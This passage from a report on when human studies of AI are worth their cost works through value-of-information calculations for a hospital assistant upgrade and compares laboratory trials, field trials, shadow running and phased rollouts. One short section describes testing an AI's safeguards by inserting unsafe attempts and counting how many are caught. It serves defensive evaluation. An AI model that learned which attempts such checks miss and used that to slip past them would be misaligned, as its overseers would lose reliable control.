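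The general formula replaces σ with s, which measures how far the study is likely to move the hospital's estimate. If e is the study's standard error,

s = σ² / √(σ² + e²)

EVSI = N × s × Ψ(|μ|/s)

Here s is 16/√32, or $2.83. The following figures keep everything else the same and change only the gain that the hospital expects beforehand.

| Expected gain per case | Chance that the new version is worse | EVPI | EVSI |
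|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $160,000 | $113,000 |
| $1 | 40% | $115,000 | $70,000 |
| $3 | 23% | $52,500 | $21,000 |
| $6 | 7% | $11,700 | $1,700 |

A study is worth most when the decision is close. If the expected gain is $6, the hospital would change its decision only if the study found a loss of more than $6 per case, which has a 1.7% chance. A study may therefore be worth less for an upgrade that looks excellent than for one that looks mediocre.

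This seems to be a reason not to run a study every time capability jumps, but a large jump may also make the effect on clinicians harder to predict. If the expected gain is $6 and the standard deviation of the prior doubles from $4 to $8, EVSI rises from $1,700 to about $80,000. A jump justifies a study to the extent that it makes the decision to switch more uncertain.

EVSI also depends on what the hospital would do without a study. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* considers the case in which nobody will use a new model until someone has validated it. With such a rule, the study in the original example is worth about $170,000 instead of $70,000. The extra $100,000 is the expected gain from switching, which the hospital could get without the study by dropping the rule.

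### How large a study to run

Suppose a study costs $10,000 to set up and $50 per case. The hospital can then compare sizes, using its original prior.

| Cases per version | EVSI | Cost | EVSI minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $32,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| 100 | $51,000 | $20,000 | $31,000 |
| 200 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 400 | $86,000 | $50,000 | $36,000 |
| 800 | $98,000 | $90,000 | $8,000 |
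| 1,600 | $106,000 | $170,000 | −$64,000 |

The best size is about 250 cases per version. Beyond that, additional cases cost more than they are worth, because EVSI can only approach EVPI. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) describes the same limit for studies that collect more data to improve a medical prediction model.

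The usual sample-size rule calls for about 25,000 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $1. The two answers differ because a significance test treats the old version as the default and requires strong evidence to reject it. The hospital has to use one version or the other, and if they differ by only $1 per case, choosing the wrong one costs relatively little. Its 250 cases would rarely settle which version is better, but they would raise its chance of choosing the better one by enough to cover the cost of the study. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, so the hospital needs more if each clinician handles many of them.

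Medical researchers have used this method to plan trials. *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* reports a pilot trial that used EVSI to choose the size of a larger one. With a year of healthy life valued at £20,000, the best size was 780 patients per group to test prescribing by pharmacists and 540 to test reviews of patients' medication. At £30,000, the best sizes fell to 690 and 460. A higher value on health can reduce the best trial size because it can make the better choice clearer in advance.

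A hospital might save money by using existing records instead of a trial, but it may need data on more people. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2022), in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, simulated data in which the people who received a treatment differed in age from those who didn't. After adjusting for age, they needed about 180 people to match the value of a randomized trial of 100 in one example, and about 2,250 to match a trial of 1,000 in another. Such an adjustment works only for measured differences, and hospital records probably don't show which clinicians were keenest to try the new version.

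### Test, act or do neither

Some decisions depend on the answer to a yes/no question. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test and treat only if it is positive. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and test if it is between them.

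The same rule works for a hospital that is unsure whether a new version is better than its current one. Suppose installing a better version brings a benefit, b, of 10 and installing a worse one does harm, h, of 5, in units of, say, $10,000. A human study correctly identifies 80% of better versions (its sensitivity) and 80% of worse ones (its specificity), at a cost, c, of 0.5. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that include the cost of the test:

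testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × h + c) / ((1 − specificity) × h + sensitivity × b) = 1.5/9 = 16.7%

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × h − c) / (specificity × h + (1 − sensitivity) × b) = 3.5/6 = 58.3%

The hospital should therefore ignore the new version if the chance that it is better is below about 17%, install it without a study if the chance is above about 58%, and run the study in between. If no study were possible, it should install the version whenever the chance was above 33%. A study is most valuable at that point, where it adds 2 units before its cost, so a study costing more than 2 units is never worthwhile here. Even a free study would be useful only if the chance was between 11% and 67%, because outside that range its result shouldn't change the decision.

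Böttcher and Felder also analyse sequences in which a doctor runs a second test only if the first is positive. If the tests' errors are independent, the order doesn't affect what the two tests reveal together, but it does affect the average cost. A cheap test that rules out many patients should therefore usually come first.

A benchmark trigger can do this for a hospital. Take the trigger from the earlier example, and suppose the 10% of releases that matter are those better than the current version. A 10% chance that a release is better is below the testing threshold, so the hospital wouldn't study it. The chance rises to 31% if the trigger fires, which makes a study worthwhile, and falls to 3% if it doesn't. Studying only the releases that set off the trigger reduces the average cost of studies from 0.5 to 0.13 per release.

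The hospital can also use prices to choose how strict to make a trigger. In the earlier comparison, catching one more important release took 4 extra studies under the middle rule and 28 under the loose rule. At $30,000 per study, catching that release would have to be worth at least $120,000 to justify the extra studies under the middle rule, and at least $840,000 under the loose rule.

### When new releases keep coming

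The EVSI of $70,000 assumes that the result is available immediately. If the result takes six months and the supplier replaces the version at the end of the year, the result can improve only 50,000 decisions, and EVSI falls to $35,000. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* makes the same argument about clinical trials. Accounting for time makes trials less likely to be worthwhile and reduces the best size for those that are.

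Waiting has a cost too. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a feasibility study for a medical trial, subtracts both the price of the research and the cost of delay from EVSI. If the hospital keeps its old version for the six months, it gives up an expected gain of $1 on each of 50,000 cases, and that $50,000 total is more than the study is worth.

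The hospital could instead install the new version at once and keep the old one for a randomly chosen comparison group. This avoids most of the cost of waiting, but it works only if the hospital can go back to the old version. Suppose going back would cost $50,000 in retraining and technical work. The hospital would then go back only if it expected to save more than $1 on each remaining case, and the study would be worth about $20,000 instead of $35,000.

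Results about AI models also become outdated sooner than results about most medical treatments, which is much of the reason human studies of AI are hard to justify. In a pilot project on choosing cancer trials, *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* assumed that each trial's findings would stay relevant for ten years and discounted future benefits by 3% a year. On those assumptions, the hospital's study would be worth about $600,000 instead of $70,000.

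A study can last longer if it produces something that later studies can reuse, such as clinicians' unaided answers or a record of how they respond to good and bad advice. Suppose a more thorough study costs $90,000 and is worth $70,000 for the current decision. Its data would also be worth $20,000 for each of the next three releases, but after each release there is a 30% chance that clinicians' behaviour has changed too much for the data to be useful. The expected value of reusing the data is

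$20,000 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³) ≈ $31,000

so the study is worth about $101,000 in total and justifies its cost. If the hospital kept only the final comparison between the two versions, the study would lose money.

Past studies can also make later ones unnecessary. If they reduce the hospital's uncertainty about an upgrade's effect from a standard deviation of $4 to $2, EVPI falls from $115,000 to about $40,000.

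### Stopping early

The hospital doesn't have to fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose it looks at the results after 100 cases per version and considers adding another 100 for $10,000.

| Gain per case in the first 100 cases | Revised estimate | Value of another 100 cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | About $400 |
| −$2 | $0 | About $65,000 |

With the first result, the hospital should stop and switch. With the second, it should continue, because the versions now look equally good and it still doesn't know which is better. Neither result would be statistically significant, since the standard error at this stage is about $5.70.

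The savings from stopping early depend on how quickly outcomes appear. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2015) showed that when outcomes are delayed, the best choice may be no trial, a trial of fixed size, or one that may stop early, depending on the expected benefit and the length of the delay. Suppose the hospital measures outcomes after 14 days, as the Kenyan trial did for treatment failure. If it enrols 20 cases a day, it will have enrolled all 400 before it knows the outcomes of the first 200, so stopping early saves nothing. At 5 cases a day, it will have enrolled about 270 by then and can still save the cost of the last 130.

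Evaluators can use a similar method for tests without people. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a tool that stops running a model on a benchmark once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In the institute's tests, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when a model appears to succeed less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. A human study of rare harm needs similar caution, because a harm that occurs once in a thousand cases may well not appear in a few hundred.

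### A framework for funding AI pilots

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies EVPI and EVSI to organizations that are considering many AI projects. It separates three decisions: what the AI may do during a pilot, whether to pay for the pilot, and whether to expand the project afterwards. EVPI is an upper limit on EVSI, so if a pilot costs more than its EVPI, the organization can reject it on financial grounds without calculating EVSI.

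The main example is an AI that handles customer refunds with three levels of authority.

| What the AI would do | Cost of pilot | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund the pilot |
| Issue each refund after staff approve it | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign the project first |
| Issue refunds by itself, up to a limit | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Don't fund this pilot |

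The project in the middle row has the highest EVSI, but under the framework its pilot gets no funding. The planned expansion would fail a separate risk check even if the pilot went perfectly, so the pilot couldn't lead to approval. Similarly, a hospital could waste money by studying an autonomous assistant that its insurer will never allow.

For the AI that issues refunds by itself, Srivastava recommends a $15,000 shadow run, in which the AI makes decisions that nobody carries out. The run's EVSI for the project's financial value is zero because it doesn't measure savings. It could show how often the AI makes errors, and so whether a more realistic pilot would be safe, but Srivastava doesn't calculate what that information is worth.

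The framework also treats tests of safety controls as expired after 180 days, and it doesn't accept evidence about an AI that only makes recommendations as grounds for letting it act by itself. A hospital, for example, couldn't use a study of clinicians working with an assistant to justify letting the assistant decide alone.

All the refund cases are synthetic. Srivastava's software passes 279 tests, which show that it follows its own rules but don't measure whether organizations make better decisions by using those rules. Srivastava chose the 180-day limit and many of the other thresholds, and they still need testing in real organizations.

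### Whom to recruit for a small trial

The calculations so far treat all clinicians as alike. If a new version helps some groups more than others, a representative sample can be the wrong choice for a small pilot. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) prove this in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*. In their model, a treatment goes on to a larger trial only if the pilot's result is statistically significant, and people adopt it only if the larger trial's result is significant too. The best design recruits from a single group when the pilot's budget is small enough, and is close to a representative sample when the budget is very large.

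Suppose a new version improves decisions by 0.4 standard deviations for emergency clinicians, who make up half of the staff, and by 0.1 for everyone else. A pilot with 50 emergency clinicians per version has a 52% chance of finding a significant improvement. In a pilot of the same size with a representative mix of staff, the average improvement is 0.25 and the chance falls to 24%, so the mixed pilot is more likely to end the project even though the new version helps both groups.

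Li and colleagues also show how to choose the group. Under certain assumptions, each group's score is proportional to

(w × expected effect + covariance with the effect in the whole population) / √(cost per participant)

where w is a positive weight. A good group is one in which the treatment probably works well, whose results predict the effect on everyone, and which is cheap to recruit. If all groups probably respond alike, this means recruiting whoever is cheapest.

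To see what counts as small, Li and colleagues simulated a pilot for a real education experiment with 6,320 students. With fewer than 323 students, it was best to recruit only from the schools where the programme seemed most promising. With more than 823, a representative sample did better. Many human studies of AI have fewer than 323 participants, including the biology trial, which had 153. The exact cutoffs depend on the effects the researchers expect.

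If people adopt the treatment straight after the pilot, with no larger trial, it is still best to recruit from a single group when the budget is small enough, but the best group may be different. When a large, representative trial will follow, a hospital can choose a pilot group with a large expected effect, because the later trial would catch treatments that don't work for everyone. A hospital that installs the new version straight after its pilot should give more weight to how well the group's results predict the effect on everyone. In the formal model's worked example, a weak AI helped junior clinicians and harmed senior ones, so a pilot with only juniors could have led the hospital to install a version that harmed its senior clinicians. The case for a single group depends on the use of significance tests. A hospital that acts on its best estimate, as in the EVSI calculation, doesn't need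 a significant result, so it has less reason to concentrate on one group.

### If the prior is a guess

The upgrade's expected gain of $1 per case and standard deviation of $4 are both guesses, but the standard deviation matters much more in deciding whether to run the study. The $30,000 study with 200 cases per version is worthwhile for any expected gain between about −$2.50 and $2.50, so the hospital doesn't need to know whether $1 or $2 is the better guess.

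| Standard deviation of the prior | EVSI of the same study |
|---|---|
| $2 | $6,000 |
| $4 | $70,000 |
| $8 | $238,000 |

A very wide prior makes almost any study look worthwhile, so it isn't a safe default. It is better to estimate the spread from how much the effects of past upgrades varied, though few organizations have the data.

Trying a range of inputs can show whether the guesses matter. *Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) does this for blood clots in the deep veins. If treatment reduces a patient's risk of death by 8 percentage points when there is a clot and raises it by 1 point when there isn't, doctors should treat anyone with more than an 11% chance of a clot. If doctors know only that the ratio of benefit to harm is between 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, the threshold is somewhere from 6% to 16%. The choice is still clear for a patient with a 3% or 40% chance of a clot.

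A hospital that decides against a study without calculating its value is still implicitly assuming that the study would cost more than it is worth. People may also combine their guesses badly. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found that most doctors wouldn't treat a patient for tuberculosis unless the chance of disease was at least 20% to 50%. Calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%, whether researchers used published risks or the doctors' own estimates.

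The doctors weren't necessarily wrong, because they may have cared about things the calculation left out, such as regret at harming a patient with unnecessary treatment. In one of the studies, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the doctors' intuitive 52.5%. An explicit calculation at least shows what the disagreement is about.

Li and colleagues point out that this calculation is limited in practice because the people who design a study and the people who act on it may have different information, and because regulators may insist on significance tests. One alternative is a minimax-regret design, which limits how far the decision could fall short of the best one in the worst case considered. It needs no prior, but someone still has to choose which cases to consider.

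### When rare disasters dominate

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the new version has a hidden fault that will cause $100 million of harm during the year. The expected cost is $100,000, which cancels the expected gain from switching. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $1 million, more than everything else in the calculation, and nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart.

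However large the stakes, a human study must be able to reveal the problem to be valuable. If the fault appears in one case out of 100,000, a study with 200 cases on the new version has a 0.2% chance of including it. The study could still be worthwhile for measuring ordinary benefits and harms, but the hospital needs another way to look for the fault.

An organization can create the dangerous situation deliberately. Srivastava proposes adding unsafe attempts to an AI's work and counting how many the safeguards catch. If they catch all of 29 attempts, the organization can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of attempts like these. If they catch all of 59, it can be equally confident that they catch at least 95%. Without adding attempts, if 1% of actions in ordinary work were unsafe attempts, the organization would have to watch about 7,200 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing 59.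 A hospital could similarly put known mistakes into an assistant's advice on simulated cases and count how many its clinicians catch. This would not show how often the assistant makes such mistakes, or whether clinicians would catch other kinds.

Srivastava also checks the risk of serious harm separately from net value, and an expansion that fails this check can't go ahead, however large its expected profit. In one synthetic example, the safeguards with the highest net value, about $2.0 million a year, fail because they leave an expected loss of $333,033, above the limit of $300,000. The limit is a judgement, and the check still relies on estimates of how often failures happen and how much each one costs. But the organization has to choose the limit openly, instead of letting a large benefit offset a serious risk unnoticed.

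For catastrophic risks, an evaluator can calculate how much difference a study would have to make to justify its cost. The $1.9 million biology trial would pay for itself if it removed about a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a trial can do that. But if a developer would release the same model with the same safeguards whatever the results, the trial would be worth nothing for that decision, however large the possible disaster.

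## Laboratory studies and field evaluations compared

A hospital that decides a human study is worth its cost must then choose between a laboratory study with set cases and a field evaluation with real patients. A laboratory study usually gives researchers more control and puts no patients at risk, while a field evaluation shows what people do under ordinary work pressure and what happens afterwards. It is harder to predict which will be faster or cost less.

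### The same X-ray, with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how 227 professional radiologists used an AI that estimates the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes.

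Each radiologist in the experiment worked under several conditions. Comparing one group with AI to another without it would have been impractical unless the effect was very large, because radiologists differ in skill and their time is expensive. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings to help them forget the cases. No hospital could do this with current patients, who need a diagnosis straight away.

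The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. The researchers could discover this only because they knew what the same radiologist had concluded from the same X-ray without AI.

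Participants in a laboratory may try less hard because nobody's treatment depends on their answers. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy, but this made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Low stakes therefore don't seem to have made them careless, but may have affected how readily they overruled the AI, since nobody would blame them for a missed tumour.

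A laboratory study also needs correct answers to score participants against. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced specialists as correct. A participant who noticed something most of the specialists had missed would have been marked wrong.

### What real work adds

Hospital records can show how people use an AI over several years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and two colleagues studied 117,063 lung scans and found that radiologists still differed widely after five years with the AI, with some rejecting half of the blood clots it flagged and others accepting nearly all of them.

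But the records often don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Only 3.8% of the patients whose first scan involved the AI had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot by then.

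Two trials of clinicians using language models show what a field evaluation can add. Everett and colleagues used written cases, which end when the physician answers, so they could measure only the quality of the reasoning. Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial in Kenyan clinics, so they could also measure whether patients' health improved. In both trials, reviewers rated clinicians' work higher with AI, but the patients in Kenya did not do measurably better.

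Testing for an effect on patients' health in the field took far more data than the laboratory study. Everett and colleagues needed an hour from each of 70 physicians, while more than 9,000 patients weren't enough to establish whether the assistant in Kenya improved their health.

Some diagnostic studies don't measure how well physicians perform with AI help, either in the laboratory or in the field. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system and generalist physicians separately worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. These results don't show how accurate physicians would be when using the AI, since they might accept most of its correct diagnoses or reject them.

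### Judging decisions when some outcomes are missing

Some real decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. When a judge releases an arrested person without bail, researchers can later check whether that person came back to court. If the judge requires cash bail, researchers can't tell what the person would have done without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* presents a method that avoids this problem and applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score, a fixed formula based mainly on criminal history and age.

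To see how the method works, suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 similar cases without it.

| | Released without bail | Came back to court | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 750 | 620 | 130 |
| Judge with score | 750 | 630 | 120 |

Random assignment gives each group the same number of people who would return to court if released, apart from chance differences. With the score, the judge released 10 more of these people, so 10 fewer were wrongly required to post bail. The judge also released 10 fewer people who missed court. The score therefore prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows how many mistakes the judge made in total. This calculation holds only if the score affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision.

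In interim data on 1,891 cases from the real trial, the judge agreed with the score's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's error rate didn't change significantly. The score alone did worse than the judge on some measures, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

A trial like this puts people outside the study at risk. If the score had misled the judge, someone could have stayed in jail unnecessarily. The judge made the final decision in every case, so such trials are possible even where the law requires a human decision. But a judge can still follow bad advice. The radiology experiment carried no such risk because doctors had already diagnosed the patients.

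### METR's trial on developers' own projects

Field experiments are safer in programming because colleagues can usually catch a bad change before anyone uses it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

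Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting a job into smaller ones once they were allowed to use AI.

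The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks unexpectedly took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
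| Measured result | +19% |

After the study, the developers still thought AI had saved them time, so asking them would have given the wrong answer. Laboratory evidence could have misled METR too. In an earlier experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. That task is self-contained and similar to much of the public code that models are trained on. METR's developers had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

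Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's unreliability. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew more about. The trial had only 16 developers, too few to establish how much each factor contributed. The result also doesn't apply to people working on small or unfamiliar projects, who might have gained a lot from the same tools.

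This field experiment was not especially slow or expensive. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for tasks that took two hours on average, or about $74,000 in all. The biology trial, a laboratory study, cost $1.9 million in total. The speed of a study depends heavily on how long the outcome takes to appear. METR knew how long each task had taken as soon as the developer finished, so it published its results in July 2025, soon after the work ended. The radiology experiment took about as long to run, from January to May 2022 according to one of its two registrations, Agarwal (2023), *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*.

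### Why the later study gave an unreliable signal

METR (2026) began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025.

| | Early-2025 trial | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the earlier trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%). New developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

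These figures suggest that AI had become more helpful, but METR considers them only very weak evidence of how much. More developers were unwilling to do half of their tasks without AI, so some of those who expected the greatest benefit didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer submits all 70 tasks with the 10% saving but only 10 with the 60% saving, the researchers will measure an average saving of about 16%. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because the developer chooses the tasks before the researchers assign them.

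Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. From what developers said, METR thinks the main cause was that they expected more from AI. But the pay and the tools changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

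The time measurements were also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. Suppose a developer gives one task to an agent, works on something else for an hour, and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's code. The task took 70 minutes from start to finish but only a little over ten minutes of the developer's attention. A study that uses the 70-minute figure could find a slowdown even if the developer finished twice as much work that day.

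METR believes the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates. Because it didn't know how much larger, it couldn't use the study to track how AI's effect was changing.

### What METR changed

In February 2026, METR announced that it would redesign its experiments and was considering several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from picking tasks to suit the condition, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the study would need more people. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing their own. METR also planned to use questionnaires, records of ordinary work and more tests of AI agents working alone.

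METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated that an experienced engineer without AI would have needed 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff spent on the same work. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, so experiments that give people one task at a time may understate how much AI can help them.

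METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. This may be because people speed up most on their least valuable tasks. Only about 2% of those invited by email responded, and the early-2025 trial had already shown how wrong such estimates can be. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

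In November, METR piloted a comparison of two AI models on fixed tasks. Nobody had to work without AI, but people no longer worked on their own projects, which had been the main strength of the original trial.

The hospital may still be able to study clinicians' ordinary work, because METR's difficulties came mostly from asking people to work without AI. If the hospital compares the old version of its assistant with a new one, every clinician has an assistant. Clinicians may resist using the old version if they hear the new one is much better, but they have less reason to refuse than METR's developers did.

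### Shadow running

Several designs fall between a laboratory study and a full field trial. One is shadow running (or shadow deployment), in which the new version runs but its advice is hidden from the people making the decisions. Wang and Baiocchi point out that researchers can also generate hidden advice for the cases in a trial that are decided without advice. The researchers in Dane County had the risk score's recommendation for every case, so they knew that the judge disagreed with the score in 30% of the cases decided without seeing it. In most of these, the score recommended bail and the judge released the person.

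Shadow running can show how often a new version's advice would differ from the old version's. If the hospital runs both versions of its assistant on the same patients and the advice differs for 5% of them, the upgrade can directly affect decisions about roughly that share, as long as both versions present their advice in the same way.

The hospital can run a much smaller trial if it runs both versions on every patient but randomizes only the patients about whom they disagree. Suppose the versions disagree about 5% of patients. With the old version, clinicians make the right decision for 80% of all patients but only 50% of those 5%, and the new version would raise that 50% to 70%. Overall accuracy would rise by just 1 point, and a trial that randomized every patient would need about 49,000 patients to detect the change reliably. The smaller trial needs about 180 disagreements, which the hospital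 would find among 3,600 patients. However, it would miss any change in how carefully clinicians check the advice that both versions give.

### Phased rollouts

A large organization often can't install a new system everywhere at once. If it chooses the order at random, the sites still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Suppose clinicians' accuracy rises from 80% to 86% at a hospital that gets the new version, and from 78% to 81% at one that is still waiting. Accuracy at the first hospital would probably have risen by about 3 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the new version is the other 3 points. With only two hospitals, something else could easily explain the difference, such as a new head of department, so the organization would want many sites or several changeover dates.

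The lung-scan AI reached eight care sites at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. Over the study period, the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed about the same. These trends don't show what the AI caused, although the steady death rates are reassuring. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered dates to estimate the AI's effects on patients' health and radiologists' skill.

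A phased rollout is easier to justify than permanently withholding the new version from some sites, since every site eventually gets it. It also limits the damage if the new version is harmful, as long as someone checks the results before each stage. But once every site has the new version, there are no sites left to compare against, so harm that takes a year to appear may go unnoticed.

### Natural experiments

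Sometimes an event outside the researchers' control creates a useful comparison. The export-control order that cut off developers' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was one example. Another may arise in radiology departments where patients go to whichever radiologist is available. If some radiologists usually accept the AI's findings and others often reject them, researchers can compare their patients' outcomes. The comparison is misleading if the radiologists who reject more findings are more skilled in other ways.

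Natural experiments can cover far more people than a trial. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million events such as code changes and meetings. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output didn't increase as much. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so review became a bottleneck. An experiment that timed individual developers would not have shown this. But the firms chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so when already about to grow or reorganize.

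The hospital could have a similar bottleneck. If the new version helps clinicians recognize more patients who need a scan, but the scanners are already fully booked, better decisions may mainly lengthen the waiting lists. This would be hard to discover with written cases.

### Which setting suits which question

The hospital should choose the setting according to what it is unsure about.

| Question | Suitable setting | Reason |
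|---|---|---|
| Can clinicians catch the new version's dangerous mistakes? | Laboratory | Researchers can include such mistakes without harming patients |
| Why do clinicians reject good advice? | Laboratory | Researchers can change one feature at a time and repeat the same cases |
| How often would the new advice differ from the old? | Shadow running | It uses the hospital's own patients without affecting their care |
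| Do clinicians use the advice when they are busy? | Field trial or phased rollout | A set task can't fully reproduce interruptions and workload |
| Does reliance or skill change over months? | Long field trial | Short sessions end before habits form |
| Do patients recover more often? | Field trial | Written cases have no later outcomes |
| Does the whole hospital treat more patients? | Phased rollout or natural experiment | The answer depends on other staff and equipment |

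Field trials are most valuable when the effect depends on something a laboratory leaves out. They add less when the laboratory task is almost the same as the real work. Radiologists often read images remotely, and those in the radiology experiment used an interface similar to their usual one. Its results therefore probably apply to ordinary radiology better than results from written cases apply to a busy clinic. But the experiment couldn't show how radiologists would behave after a year of using the AI.

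### When a laboratory result justifies a field study

Before starting a field study, the hospital should estimate how much of a laboratory gain would remain at work. Suppose that, on difficult written cases, clinicians are right 8 percentage points more often with the new version than with the old. If a quarter of real patients have problems this difficult, and clinicians consult the assistant about half of them, the expected improvement across all patients is

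8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point

If one in ten of these better decisions prevents a treatment failure, the upgrade prevents 1 failure per 1,000 patients. With a failure rate of about 2%, as in the Kenyan trial, a field study would need roughly 300,000 patients per version to detect that difference reliably. The hospital shouldn't attempt such a study, even though the laboratory result was good and the benefit might be real.

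The hospital could instead study clinicians' decisions about difficult patients, where the expected gain is 4 percentage points. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 64% would take about 2,300 patients per version, or more if each clinician treats many of them. The hospital would use the laboratory result to choose which patients to study and what to measure.

A field study can still be worthwhile after a laboratory study finds no average benefit. In the radiology experiment, the AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. A hospital could change the system to show only confident estimates, repeat the laboratory test, and run a field study if radiologists then did better. A null result is also weaker evidence if participants had little practice, because they may need weeks to learn to use the system well.

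If the laboratory study shows that clinicians often accept dangerous advice, the hospital should fix that problem before involving patients, even if the average result is good. Otherwise, a field study would expose some patients to mistakes that the hospital already knows its clinicians miss.

For low-risk uses, the hospital can skip the laboratory study. A phased rollout may be cheaper than recruiting people for an artificial task if an assistant only drafts appointment letters, staff check each one before sending it, and the hospital can return to the old version within a day. The hospital already records how many appointments patients miss, so it would need little extra data to see whether the new letters worked better.

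## Keeping the comparison valid while models and users change

Human studies in laboratories or workplaces can take months. In that time the supplier may update the model, participants may get better at using it, and the tools available to everyone else may change. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about these problems. All had run such studies or were running them, almost all were at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews show what experienced researchers worry about, but not how often each problem spoils a study or how well the proposed remedies work.

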